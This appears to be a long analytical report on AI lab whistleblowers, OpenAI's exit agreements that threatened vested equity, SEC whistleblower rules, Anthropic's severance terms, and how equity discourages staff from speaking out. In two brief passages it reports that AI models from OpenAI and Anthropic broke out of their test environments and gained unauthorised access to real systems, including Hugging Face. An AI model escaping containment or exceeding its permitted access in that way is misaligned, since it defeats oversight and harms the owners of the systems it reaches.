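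### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Coxon's resignation in September is the hardest case to judge, because he accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly but not of breaking a safety rule. He had researched how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

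In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought staff could be too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this paranoia helped them justify continuing. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

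His admission makes him more credible, since someone who wanted to damage Anthropic would probably have left it out. It also limits what his posts reveal to outsiders. He objected to the race itself, so the posts aren't evidence of a hidden failure.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic revealed at least as much as Coxon did. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. This is more informative than his estimate of the chance of extinction, because he should know whether such a plan exists. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's cognitive oversight team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both men kept their jobs at the time, so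 at least in this case employees could say alarming things about Anthropic without having to leave.

Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reports that sceptics think talk of human extinction helps AI companies make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt, and that motive seems unlikely because he had just given up his shares. A better objection is that he added little to a familiar argument. Nolan notes that a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, had already found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI.

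Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had called for AI regulation before, so Coxon provided useful support for a view the senator already held.

### Did Coxon move the companies?

On 12 September, within a week of Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down. The companies had other reasons to slow down, so the timing alone does not show that Coxon's resignation changed his mind. During the summer, AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their work while they investigated, and Nolan attributes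 the pauses partly to growing concern among staff.

On 6 September, before Coxon posted anything, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. He favoured voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for all the companies. Anthropic had also recently said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Since leaders at both companies were already moving in this direction, Amodei would probably have called for a slowdown that autumn even if Coxon had left quietly.

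Coxon may have affected when Amodei published or how many people paid attention. A draft from August would show that the essay came before the resignation, while internal messages might show that the resignation led Amodei to publish sooner. Without such evidence, the security incidents are the stronger explanation. They gave the companies a concrete failure to fix, and they would have alarmed customers and regulators even if no employee had spoken out.

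The employees may have had more influence before September. A manager who has read a letter from more than a thousand colleagues could take a security incident more seriously than one who is hearing the concern for the first time. In that case, staff pressure and the incidents both contributed to the change, and nobody can attribute it to just one of them.

| Episode | Cost to the speaker | New fact | Company's answer | What changed |
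|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, resignation and testimony, 2024 | Economic and legal pressure | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | OpenAI had already told senators it was dedicated to rigorous safety | Evidence for Congress, but no federal law that year |
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Put his equity at risk | Pressure on research about AGI risks; an estimate that nearly half the AGI safety staff had left | OpenAI defended its record and welcomed debate | Attention to OpenAI's exit terms |
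| Sutskever, May 2024 | Left the company he co-founded | None | He made no complaint to answer | Superalignment lost its most influential advocate |
| Leike, May 2024 | Gave up his post, then joined Anthropic | His team had struggled for computing power | OpenAI agreed that safety work had to grow and defended its methods | OpenAI disbanded the team and soon created a safety committee |
| Brundage, October 2024 | Gave up a senior post | None about misconduct | OpenAI moved his staff to other teams | The AGI Readiness team ended |
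| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Six of 13 signed anonymously | Few details about safety | OpenAI defended its record and pointed to a hotline | Senators used the complaints to question OpenAI |
| Former employees' brief, April 2025 | Markov risked the value of his OpenAI equity | His account of what Altman told staff about exit terms | OpenAI said its nonprofit and mission would remain | The judge rejected the brief; its effect on the restructuring is unclear |
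| Sharma, February 2026 | Left his job | None about a specific decision | Anthropic thanked him and played down his role | No visible change in policy |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Left her job | Little beyond a public decision | OpenAI had promised that advertising would not affect answers | No visible change in policy |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Low, because management approved | More than 1,300 staff supported tools for slowing down | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | May have contributed to the summer's pauses |
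| Coxon, September 2026 | Gave up unvested equity | No safety breach; colleagues said Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence | No immediate comment from either company; Anthropic later pointed to its safeguards | Sanders promised a bill; any effect on Amodei's essay is unproven |

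## Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements

In the spring of 2024 people kept leaving OpenAI's safety teams, and few of them gave reasons. Jan Leike at first announced only that he had resigned. He explained why on 17 May, and the same day Kelsey Piper reported one cause of the silence in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and they could lose their vested equity if they refused.

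### How people left OpenAI before May 2024

Piper published much of the paperwork in a second report for Vox on 22 May. The incorporation documents of the company that handled OpenAI employees' equity required anyone who left to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. OpenAI repeated this condition in a letter to departing staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019.

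OpenAI's release included the usual waiver of legal claims, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and a promise not to reveal the agreement, so even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the wording. Former employees could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

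Departing employees had little time to consider these agreements. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the equity documents allowed 60. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *OpenAI Fallout* that the company always gave more time to people who insisted, but someone reading those emails could not have counted on that.

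One employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own his units but might be unable to sell them for years. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and let it cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

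Shen (2024) writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that promises not to criticise an employer have been a standard part of separation agreements for years. But a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening equity people had already earned was "egregious and unusual". Someone who drafts such contracts for a living told Mowshowitz that staff with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but that a seven-day deadline was highly unusual and 21 days more typical.

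The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreements since 2017. The figure is rough because its compilers had an incomplete list of former staff and could not see who had signed. The threat to equity did not apply to all of them. For example, one person who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still only a nonprofit, had no equity.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

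Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his vested equity when he refused to sign in April 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the amount at nearly $2 million, but the Vox article they link to doesn't contain that figure. In it, Piper reported only that Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have become a huge sum. The figure is plausible but unconfirmed, since Vox described vested equity at OpenAI as often worth millions. The value would also depend on the date, because his units were a claim on future profits.

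Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he remained free to explain why he had left and to tell people that the agreement existed. Mowshowitz writes that nobody outside knew about it because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That is probably too strong, since Vox reported only that most people gave in. Two other former employees, Gretchen Krueger and Cullen O'Keefe, were not subject to the agreement either, though OpenAI may never have offered it to them. Still, Kokotajlo's public refusal made the terms hard to keep secret.

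OpenAI backed down the following month and promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity under that promise, so his refusal to sign seems to have cost him none of what he had already earned, though he could not have known this in April.

### The apology and the release

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

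On 18 May, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised for it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Four days later, Vox published the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the provision and Altman's signature. Kwon had signed the letter setting a 60-day deadline for signing, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that banned criticism.

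The signatures weaken Altman's claim, since the clause was unusual and concerned something employees cared about intensely. They don't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the documents. Kwon told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, yet Mowshowitz points out that Lightcap signed exit papers with the same kind of language as late as 29 April.

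OpenAI then sent a memo to former employees. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*, which summarises a CNBC report, it also shared the memo with current staff. OpenAI said it had not cancelled any vested units and promised not to. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from theirs "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Mowshowitz thought that prominent leavers such as Dario Amodei might have negotiated mutual agreements. If so, the exception could still restrict some of Anthropic's founders, who know OpenAI's early history well.

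The release had other weaknesses. Some people received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, not that it had cancelled it. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. She noted on LessWrong that both sides had to sign any change to the original agreement, which made the legal force of an email unclear.

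OpenAI also made no clear promise about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. Mowshowitz objected that this was no promise to people who refused to sign or who criticised the company.

### The complaint to the SEC

Anonymous whistleblowers at OpenAI took the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets, in June 2024. Their lawyers followed up on 1 July with a letter to its chair, which The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made public that month. In Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm listed four alleged violations:

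1. The ban on criticism made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
3. They had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke the law.
4. They had to give up the rewards that the government pays to successful whistleblowers.

The legal basis is Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule, reproduced in The National Law Review, forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, even if the company never sues.

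The SEC has applied the rule to small companies as well as large ones. JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* describes the SEC's 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a clean-technology company with 236 employees, over separation agreements. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible breaches of securities law. An OpenAI researcher who thought the company had deceived investors about its safeguards could rely on the rule to report this to the SEC, but it would not help her if she only thought a lawful product was dangerous, or if she wanted to tell a newspaper.

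The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. Their lawyer told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not find out whether the agency had opened an investigation. In the 1 August letter about OpenAI's agreements, Senator Grassley's office asked Altman how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, how each had ended, and how often employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities.

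No penalty against OpenAI is publicly known. The SEC's May 2026 settlement with the shoe retailer Foot Locker was its first under this rule since January 2025, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), so it reached no such settlement with OpenAI in between. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement in which departing staff gave up their right to a reward. At that rate, 500 agreements would have cost OpenAI $500,000, a trivial sum for a company then worth about $80 billion. The SEC could have asked for more, but a company might have fought a larger penalty. All of these cases have settled, as Troutman (2026) points out, so no court has decided whether such terms impede whistleblowers.

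### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 a LessWrong user alleged that Anthropic, too, had asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not mention. He relied on private information that he would not share, and he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

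The co-founder also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, had worked at Anthropic for six months until mid-2022, and his agreement explicitly barred him from mentioning it. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* quotes a clause in which both sides promised to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. Anthropic later explained that it was not denying it had offered confidential agreements, only saying that people were now free to discuss them.

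Nanda described much gentler treatment than departing OpenAI employees had received. Anthropic paid him cash to sign and could not threaten his equity, because he had none. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes. The non-disparagement clause bound Anthropic as well as him, and it let him make disclosures protected by British law, report crimes to the police and report regulatory breaches to a regulator. When he asked in 2024, Anthropic released him from both the non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. He still thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

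A departing researcher who is offered $50,000 in new money to promise silence can refuse and keep everything she already had. If the company instead threatens to take away $2 million of her vested equity, she must give up her own property to stay free to speak. OpenAI's threat to vested equity was therefore far more coercive. But once someone had signed at either company, the public had no way to tell whether they were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had promised to be.

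Anthropic has not said how many people signed. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss rather than to those who resign, and one employee who left in June 2023 reported not being offered any. Little is public about the current terms at other labs. One former employee of OpenAI and Alphabet wrote on LessWrong that Alphabet had asked only for an ordinary, time-limited promise not to lure away its staff or customers, though it may have asked others for more.

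### Why an unenforceable agreement can still silence people

OpenAI might well have lost in court. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post by a lawyer, argues that contract law generally requires each side to give something. OpenAI offered people only the vested units they already owned. The post also argues that agreeing to sign a "general release" on leaving did not commit an employee to a lifelong ban on criticism, because the term does not normally mean that.

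The lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, so the opinion was tentative. According to the post, the agreement might still have been valid if OpenAI had defined "general release" unusually broadly in the employment contract, or had offered something small in return, such as a promise not to criticise the employee. An agreement like Nanda's, with cash and a mutual promise, would be much harder to attack on these grounds.

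Even a weak agreement is expensive to test. Let q be the chance that the company acts against a critic, L her legal costs, p the chance that it wins, and D what she loses if it does. Then:

expected cost of speaking = q × (L + p × D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the company takes legal action against a former employee who criticizes it. Her lawyers would cost $200,000, and the company would have a 10% chance of winning, in which case she would lose another $2 million. Her expected cost of speaking is $80,000. Even if the agreement were certainly void, she would still face an expected $40,000 in legal fees. Few people would pay that to publish a critical blog post. The average also understates the deterrent for someone whose equity is most of her savings. OpenAI's agreement had no limit on damages, so she could not be sure how much she would lose if the company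 won.

The tender-offer threat was even stronger because OpenAI could carry it out without a court, by leaving a critic out of the next sale. She would then have to sue while unable to sell the equity that might have paid her lawyers.

Secrecy made all of this worse, because a person who thought the terms outrageous could not compare them with a former colleague's or join others in challenging them. Even after receiving the release email, one former employee could not announce that OpenAI had released him from the agreement, because he still had a duty not to reveal that it had existed. He asked the company for permission to speak and said nothing until it agreed.

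Outsiders also misread the silence of former employees, who may not be free to criticise the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a partial remedy borrowed from telecommunications companies, some of which publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for customer data and delete it if they receive one. Former OpenAI staff could similarly announce that they were free to criticise the company, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released from their agreements.

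The authors worried particularly about former staff who went on to test AI models or advise governments. One reader objected that such people already avoid criticising individual companies to look impartial, so the agreement might change little. That may be true of their public statements, but an official who could face a ruinous claim from a company has a conflict of interest that her employer should know about.

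It is hard to tell how much criticism OpenAI's agreements prevented. Barnes wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she honoured it mainly because she wanted labs to trust her with confidential information. When Nanda regained his freedom to criticise Anthropic, he had nothing very damaging to say. His main complaint was that the company was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between labs.

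Mowshowitz suspects a much larger effect and suggests that Altman's dismissal in November 2023 might have lasted if former employees had been free to describe his conduct. That is possible, but the directors who dismissed him gave the public hardly any detail, and their silence may have mattered more.

### What companies may fairly keep secret

AI labs have good reasons to require confidentiality. They want to keep their designs from rivals, and they must protect what customers tell their chatbots. Security is perhaps the strongest reason. When William Saunders told senators that engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls, he did not need to explain the method, and publishing it could have helped a thief.

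A lab's need to protect confidential information does not justify a ban on criticism, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects that information. A non-disparagement agreement adds only a ban on criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

| What a former employee says | Under a confidentiality agreement | Under a non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The company's published safety policy is good | Allowed | Allowed |
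| The company's published safety policy is too weak | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An unreleased model has a brilliant design, which works like this | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Internal records show that the company ended a safety test early | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A company can also sue over false and damaging statements under defamation law, without any such agreement. Its best argument for a non-disparagement agreement is that if a fired employee complains in public, it may be unable to answer without revealing private facts about that person or their colleagues. The company might reasonably pay for a promise not to argue about the dismissal, but that promise need not cover its safety policies, last for life or be secret.

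Letting an adult accept money for her silence seems fair when the silence covers a quarrel about office politics. A defender of broader agreements might apply the same reasoning to safety concerns at an AI lab, but the people who might be harmed by an unreported danger have no say in the agreement and may never learn that it exists.

### What confidentiality still blocks

Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements did more than non-disparagement clauses to stop criticism of labs. OpenAI has dropped its ban on disparagement, but that does not free a researcher to publish facts such as a failed test she saw or the number of chips her team received. OpenAI's stated reason for firing the three researchers in 2026 was also a breach of confidentiality rather than criticism.

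Critics also face pressures that don't depend on a contract, and ending non-disparagement agreements removes none of them. Barnes's examples of what labs can do included becoming less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforcing confidentiality rules more strictly against her, and making life harder for her friends inside the company. She also mentioned that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

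She favoured clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when they must disclose confidential information to do so. Several bills in Congress would provide some of this. She also liked a proposal by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, that a company could adopt on its own. The company would designate certain public statements that employees could correct anonymously, and publish the corrections beside them. For example, if a lab promised to pause development at a certain capability level until it had a particular safeguard, an employee could add that the safeguard did not yet work. Readers would learn that the promise was in doubt without seeing the design of the model.

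## How equity raises the price of leaving and speaking

A researcher who never promised to stay quiet may still have most of her savings in her employer's shares. Equity can discourage her from acting on a concern in four ways. If she leaves, she forfeits her unvested equity. If she criticises the company and its value falls, the equity she keeps is worth less. A private company can also decide whether and when she may turn her shares into cash. Finally, a large stake may lead her to underestimate the danger, so that she never has a concern to raise.

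### A researcher with $5 million at stake

Suppose a researcher has $3 million of unvested equity, which she would lose by resigning. If a rival lab offers her $2 million of its own equity, moving there costs her $1 million. If she resigns because she thinks nobody should be building these systems, she probably gets no replacement equity and loses the whole $3 million. Unvested equity therefore makes leaving much more expensive for people who oppose building these systems at all than for people who prefer a different lab.

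OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024 threatened vested equity too. Under terms like those, she would have up to $5 million at stake.

Speaking up while she stays costs her less than resigning. If objecting inside the company carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $300,000, or 10% of her unvested $3 million. If she criticises the company in public and its value falls by 5%, she loses $250,000, assuming she keeps her full $5 million stake. Had she already resigned, the same fall would cost her $100,000, because she would have only the vested $2 million.

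These sums are small compared with those at Anthropic. The gap between share price and purchase price on its unvested options was about $48 billion at the end of June 2026, based on figures International Business Times UK took from its filing. Divided equally among the 5,300 people it employed in September, that would be about $9 million each. The actual distribution is probably very uneven, since early staff received their options when the company was worth far less.

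| Effect | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it keeps people quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiting unvested equity | Standard vesting terms | Inferred; Coxon's case shows that it doesn't stop everyone |
| Lower value of equity kept | True of any shareholder if the price falls, but the effect of criticism on the price is uncertain | Indirect, from companies that falsified their accounts |
| Company control over sales | OpenAI's old documents and its threat to one leaver | Inferred from the size of the threat |
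| Biased judgement of risk | None specific to AI labs | Inferred |

The bias is the hardest of these to test, because the person who has it would sincerely deny it. Samuel Marks has remarked that more senior people at Anthropic tended to be more worried, which counts against a strong bias, since senior people usually hold the most equity. But someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still reach a conclusion that suits her finances, for example, that her own lab must stay in the lead.

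### Research on stock options and whistleblowing

The best-known study of equity and silence concerns accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misstate their accounts give ordinary employees more stock options. Such companies usually exaggerate their performance to raise the share price, so an employee with options gains as long as the misstatement stays hidden.

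Fortune (2017) reported on a study of 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The firms issued 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting. Their grants to ordinary staff from the start of the violation until its discovery averaged 2.49% of shares outstanding, compared with 1.62% at comparison firms. The misreporting firms that granted more options in those years were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

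This fits the idea that options keep employees quiet, but other explanations are possible. Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. A company whose inflated results let it expand might grant more options simply because it is hiring. The sample also leaves out companies that were never sued because their staff kept the fraud secret, which could make the measured effect too small.

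Equity might also encourage people to report problems. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes an argument that executives with stock want the company to do well over many years, and so want to stop a fraud before it grows. But it also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock discouraged reporting, similar to what Call and his co-authors found. Large equity grants to ordinary staff may also draw closer attention from those who monitor a company's financial reporting, according to a study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019).

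These results transfer imperfectly to AI labs. Options can be much more sensitive than shares to price changes. Anthropic's shares traded at $91.88 on 27 November 2026. At that price, an option to buy a share at $80 would be worth a gain of $11.88, and a 5% fall in the share price would wipe out 39% of that gain. The average Anthropic option in June let its holder buy at $2.89, so the same fall would reduce the holder's gain by only about 5%. Later hires increasingly receive restricted stock units instead of options, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), and the value of those units moves with the share price.

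Investors also learn from the discovery of a fraud that the accounts were false, whereas they may learn little from a warning about AI that the company hasn't already told them. About ten weeks after Coxon's posts, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first indicated. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that investors wanted several times as many shares as were available. Some investors had earlier expected a valuation of about $2 trillion rather than the roughly $1.5 trillion it reached. Coxon might have contributed to that fall in expectations, but nothing ties it to him. If a warning with more than 115 million views did so little visible damage, most critics probably needn't worry much that speaking out will lower the value of their own shares.

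A lawsuit against a lab can threaten the value of its employees' equity. Todor Markov held OpenAI equity when he supported Elon Musk's case against the company, and Musk later sought as much as $150 billion. In 2026 a jury found for Altman because Musk had sued too late, which removed that threat to Markov's equity.

### Coxon's forfeited equity

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months. He told Mills that employees must stay six months before their stock vests, so he left two months before he would have received any. He kept his OpenAI equity and has not disclosed its value.

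The value of what Coxon gave up at Anthropic is not public either. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported data in which Anthropic's engineers had a median total pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. At that rate, six months of equity would be worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000. Coxon trained frontier models, so his award may have been much larger, and he forfeited everything due to vest after the first six months as well.

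Coxon could have waited until early November, collected his first shares just before Anthropic listed, and then posted the same accusations. His decision not to wait is good evidence that he meant them. As he told Mills, he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. But he still had a stake in OpenAI, so someone who thinks extinction warnings are advertising for the whole industry could reply that he stood to gain from the hype. Someone else could point out that accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility went against his interest as a part-owner.

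The sacrifice shows much less about whether he is right. A researcher who is honestly mistaken forfeits the same shares as one who is correct. In the earlier example of a safety-motivated employee's general alarm, an honest warning raised the estimated probability of a serious problem from 20% to 33%. Giving up money can persuade outsiders that a warning is honest, but it can't raise their estimate above 33% unless it also reveals something about the evidence.

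NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* describes a Stanford event in November where Coxon said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. A professor asked him why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares. Coxon answered that he liked money, and agreed that it was "blood money". He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. By 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to the contents list of Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

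The size of a sacrifice also depends on what the person has left. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Coxon said the financial cost barely entered into his decision. That may reflect the strength of his fears, but he was also a former OpenAI researcher with equity there, and could afford to lose the equity from his first few months at Anthropic. A colleague with no other savings would have needed more courage to do the same.

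### Selling shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

Before a company goes public, it can hurt a critic by excluding her from tender offers, even if she keeps all her shares. If the researcher with $2 million of vested equity would accept $1.2 million in cash rather than wait years to sell, being excluded costs her $800,000. OpenAI's staff had a share sale pending when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so they had reason to care whether the sale went ahead.

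Employees who can't sell their shares in a tender offer can end up better off. Anthropic's offer in April 2026 paid $25.91 a share, less than a third of the price at which the company listed that November, so anyone who couldn't sell in April and still held the shares at the listing was much richer for it. But employees couldn't have relied on that in April, and someone who needs to pay for a house or a lawyer may be unable to wait.

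Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, at an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all promised shares. The shares opened at $111.50, fell below the offer price on 24 November and closed at $91.88 three days later, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). The drop from the opening price to $83 would have cost someone with a $5 million stake about $1.3 million, five times the loss from the 5% fall in the earlier example.

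A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing, covers most of the shares that existing shareholders hold. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that Anthropic's prospectus puts current and former employees in the same early release group, along with consultants and non-founder directors. This group could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The co-founders must generally wait until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, though they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings some months before that.

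Mint reports that after the early releases of 10% and then 35% of their shares, most of Anthropic's staff will need a 10b5-1 plan to sell shares. The plan fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and companies usually impose it only on senior managers. Anthropic's staff can set one up only during a five-day window around each set of quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. An employee who decides to sell just after a window closes may wait about five months.

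The plans let executives discuss sensitive information with staff while reducing the risk that someone trades on it. An employee who learned of a safety failure and sold her shares before the failure became public might be breaking the law, and a plan she had made earlier would help protect her. But the plan also makes it hard for her to sell before speaking out unless she can wait several months.

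A public listing gives Anthropic less power over an individual critic. In a tender offer, the company can choose who takes part. After a listing, Anthropic sets the dates on which current employees can sell, but a former employee can sell to any buyer on the exchange once her shares are free of restrictions.

OpenAI remains private. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, writes that people now expect it to list in 2027. OpenAI moved to restricted stock units in January 2026, but its staff still depend largely on sales the company arranges to turn their equity into cash. In 2024, it stopped short of promising that critics could take part in such sales.

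### When equity makes it easier to speak

Once employees have turned enough equity into cash, they can afford to lose their jobs. Suppose the researcher's $2 million of vested equity were in Anthropic shares. The two releases would let her sell 45% of it, for $900,000 before tax if the price held steady. That is roughly three to four years of a median engineer's cash pay. Selling would also leave her with less to lose if the share price fell, and perhaps less reason to believe what suits the company.

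Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. This fits the idea that financial security helps people leave, though they may also have needed those years to lose confidence in their employer. A rich employee may also retire without speaking out.

A rising share price, however, gives employees with unvested equity more reason to stay. Restricted stock worth $1 million at Anthropic's April tender price was worth $3.2 million at the November offer price, so anyone whose award had not yet vested had more than three times as much to lose by leaving. The same listing can therefore make it easier for a long-serving employee to leave and harder for a recent recruit.

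Many of Anthropic's early staff plan to give away much of their wealth. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Infobae reports that about half the staff are in a programme that matches their donations with additional shares. An employee who plans to donate her shares has less personal spending at stake, which might make her more willing to speak out.

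But a pledge can also preserve an employee's incentive to protect the share price. Suppose the researcher pledges 80% of her $5 million stake and the company's value then falls by 5%. She loses $50,000 and her chosen charities lose $200,000. If she cares about those charities as much as about her own spending, she has as much reason to protect the share price as before. She may even feel better about staying quiet, because she is now doing it for others. Some pledges are also revocable, including Jack Clark's 80% pledge (Lake, 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*).

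Once an employee has donated her shares, she no longer has a personal stake in them, but the recipient may still depend on the company's value. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies going public. If safety organisations come to rely on donated lab shares, a researcher who leaves a lab to criticise it from a nonprofit may find that her new salary depends on the same share price. A charity that sells donated shares quickly avoids much of this problem, but it still has reason to want future gifts to be large.

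### What a lab could change

A private lab could guarantee former employees access to share sales. Its equity documents would let everyone with vested equity sell the same proportion, at the same price and time, whether or not they still work there and whatever they have said about the company. This would be a small burden on the lab, since it could still limit the total size of each sale. The guarantee should be a contractual right, because a lab can quietly abandon an informal practice. It would protect the researcher's $2 million of vested equity, but not the $3 million she forfeits by leaving.

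A lab could slightly reduce the equity employees lose by leaving if it let shares vest every month from the start. Someone who left after four months would then keep four months' worth. Labs have a fair reason to impose a longer first wait, which is to avoid giving shares to people who leave almost at once. Monthly vesting would also barely help someone with years of equity still to vest.

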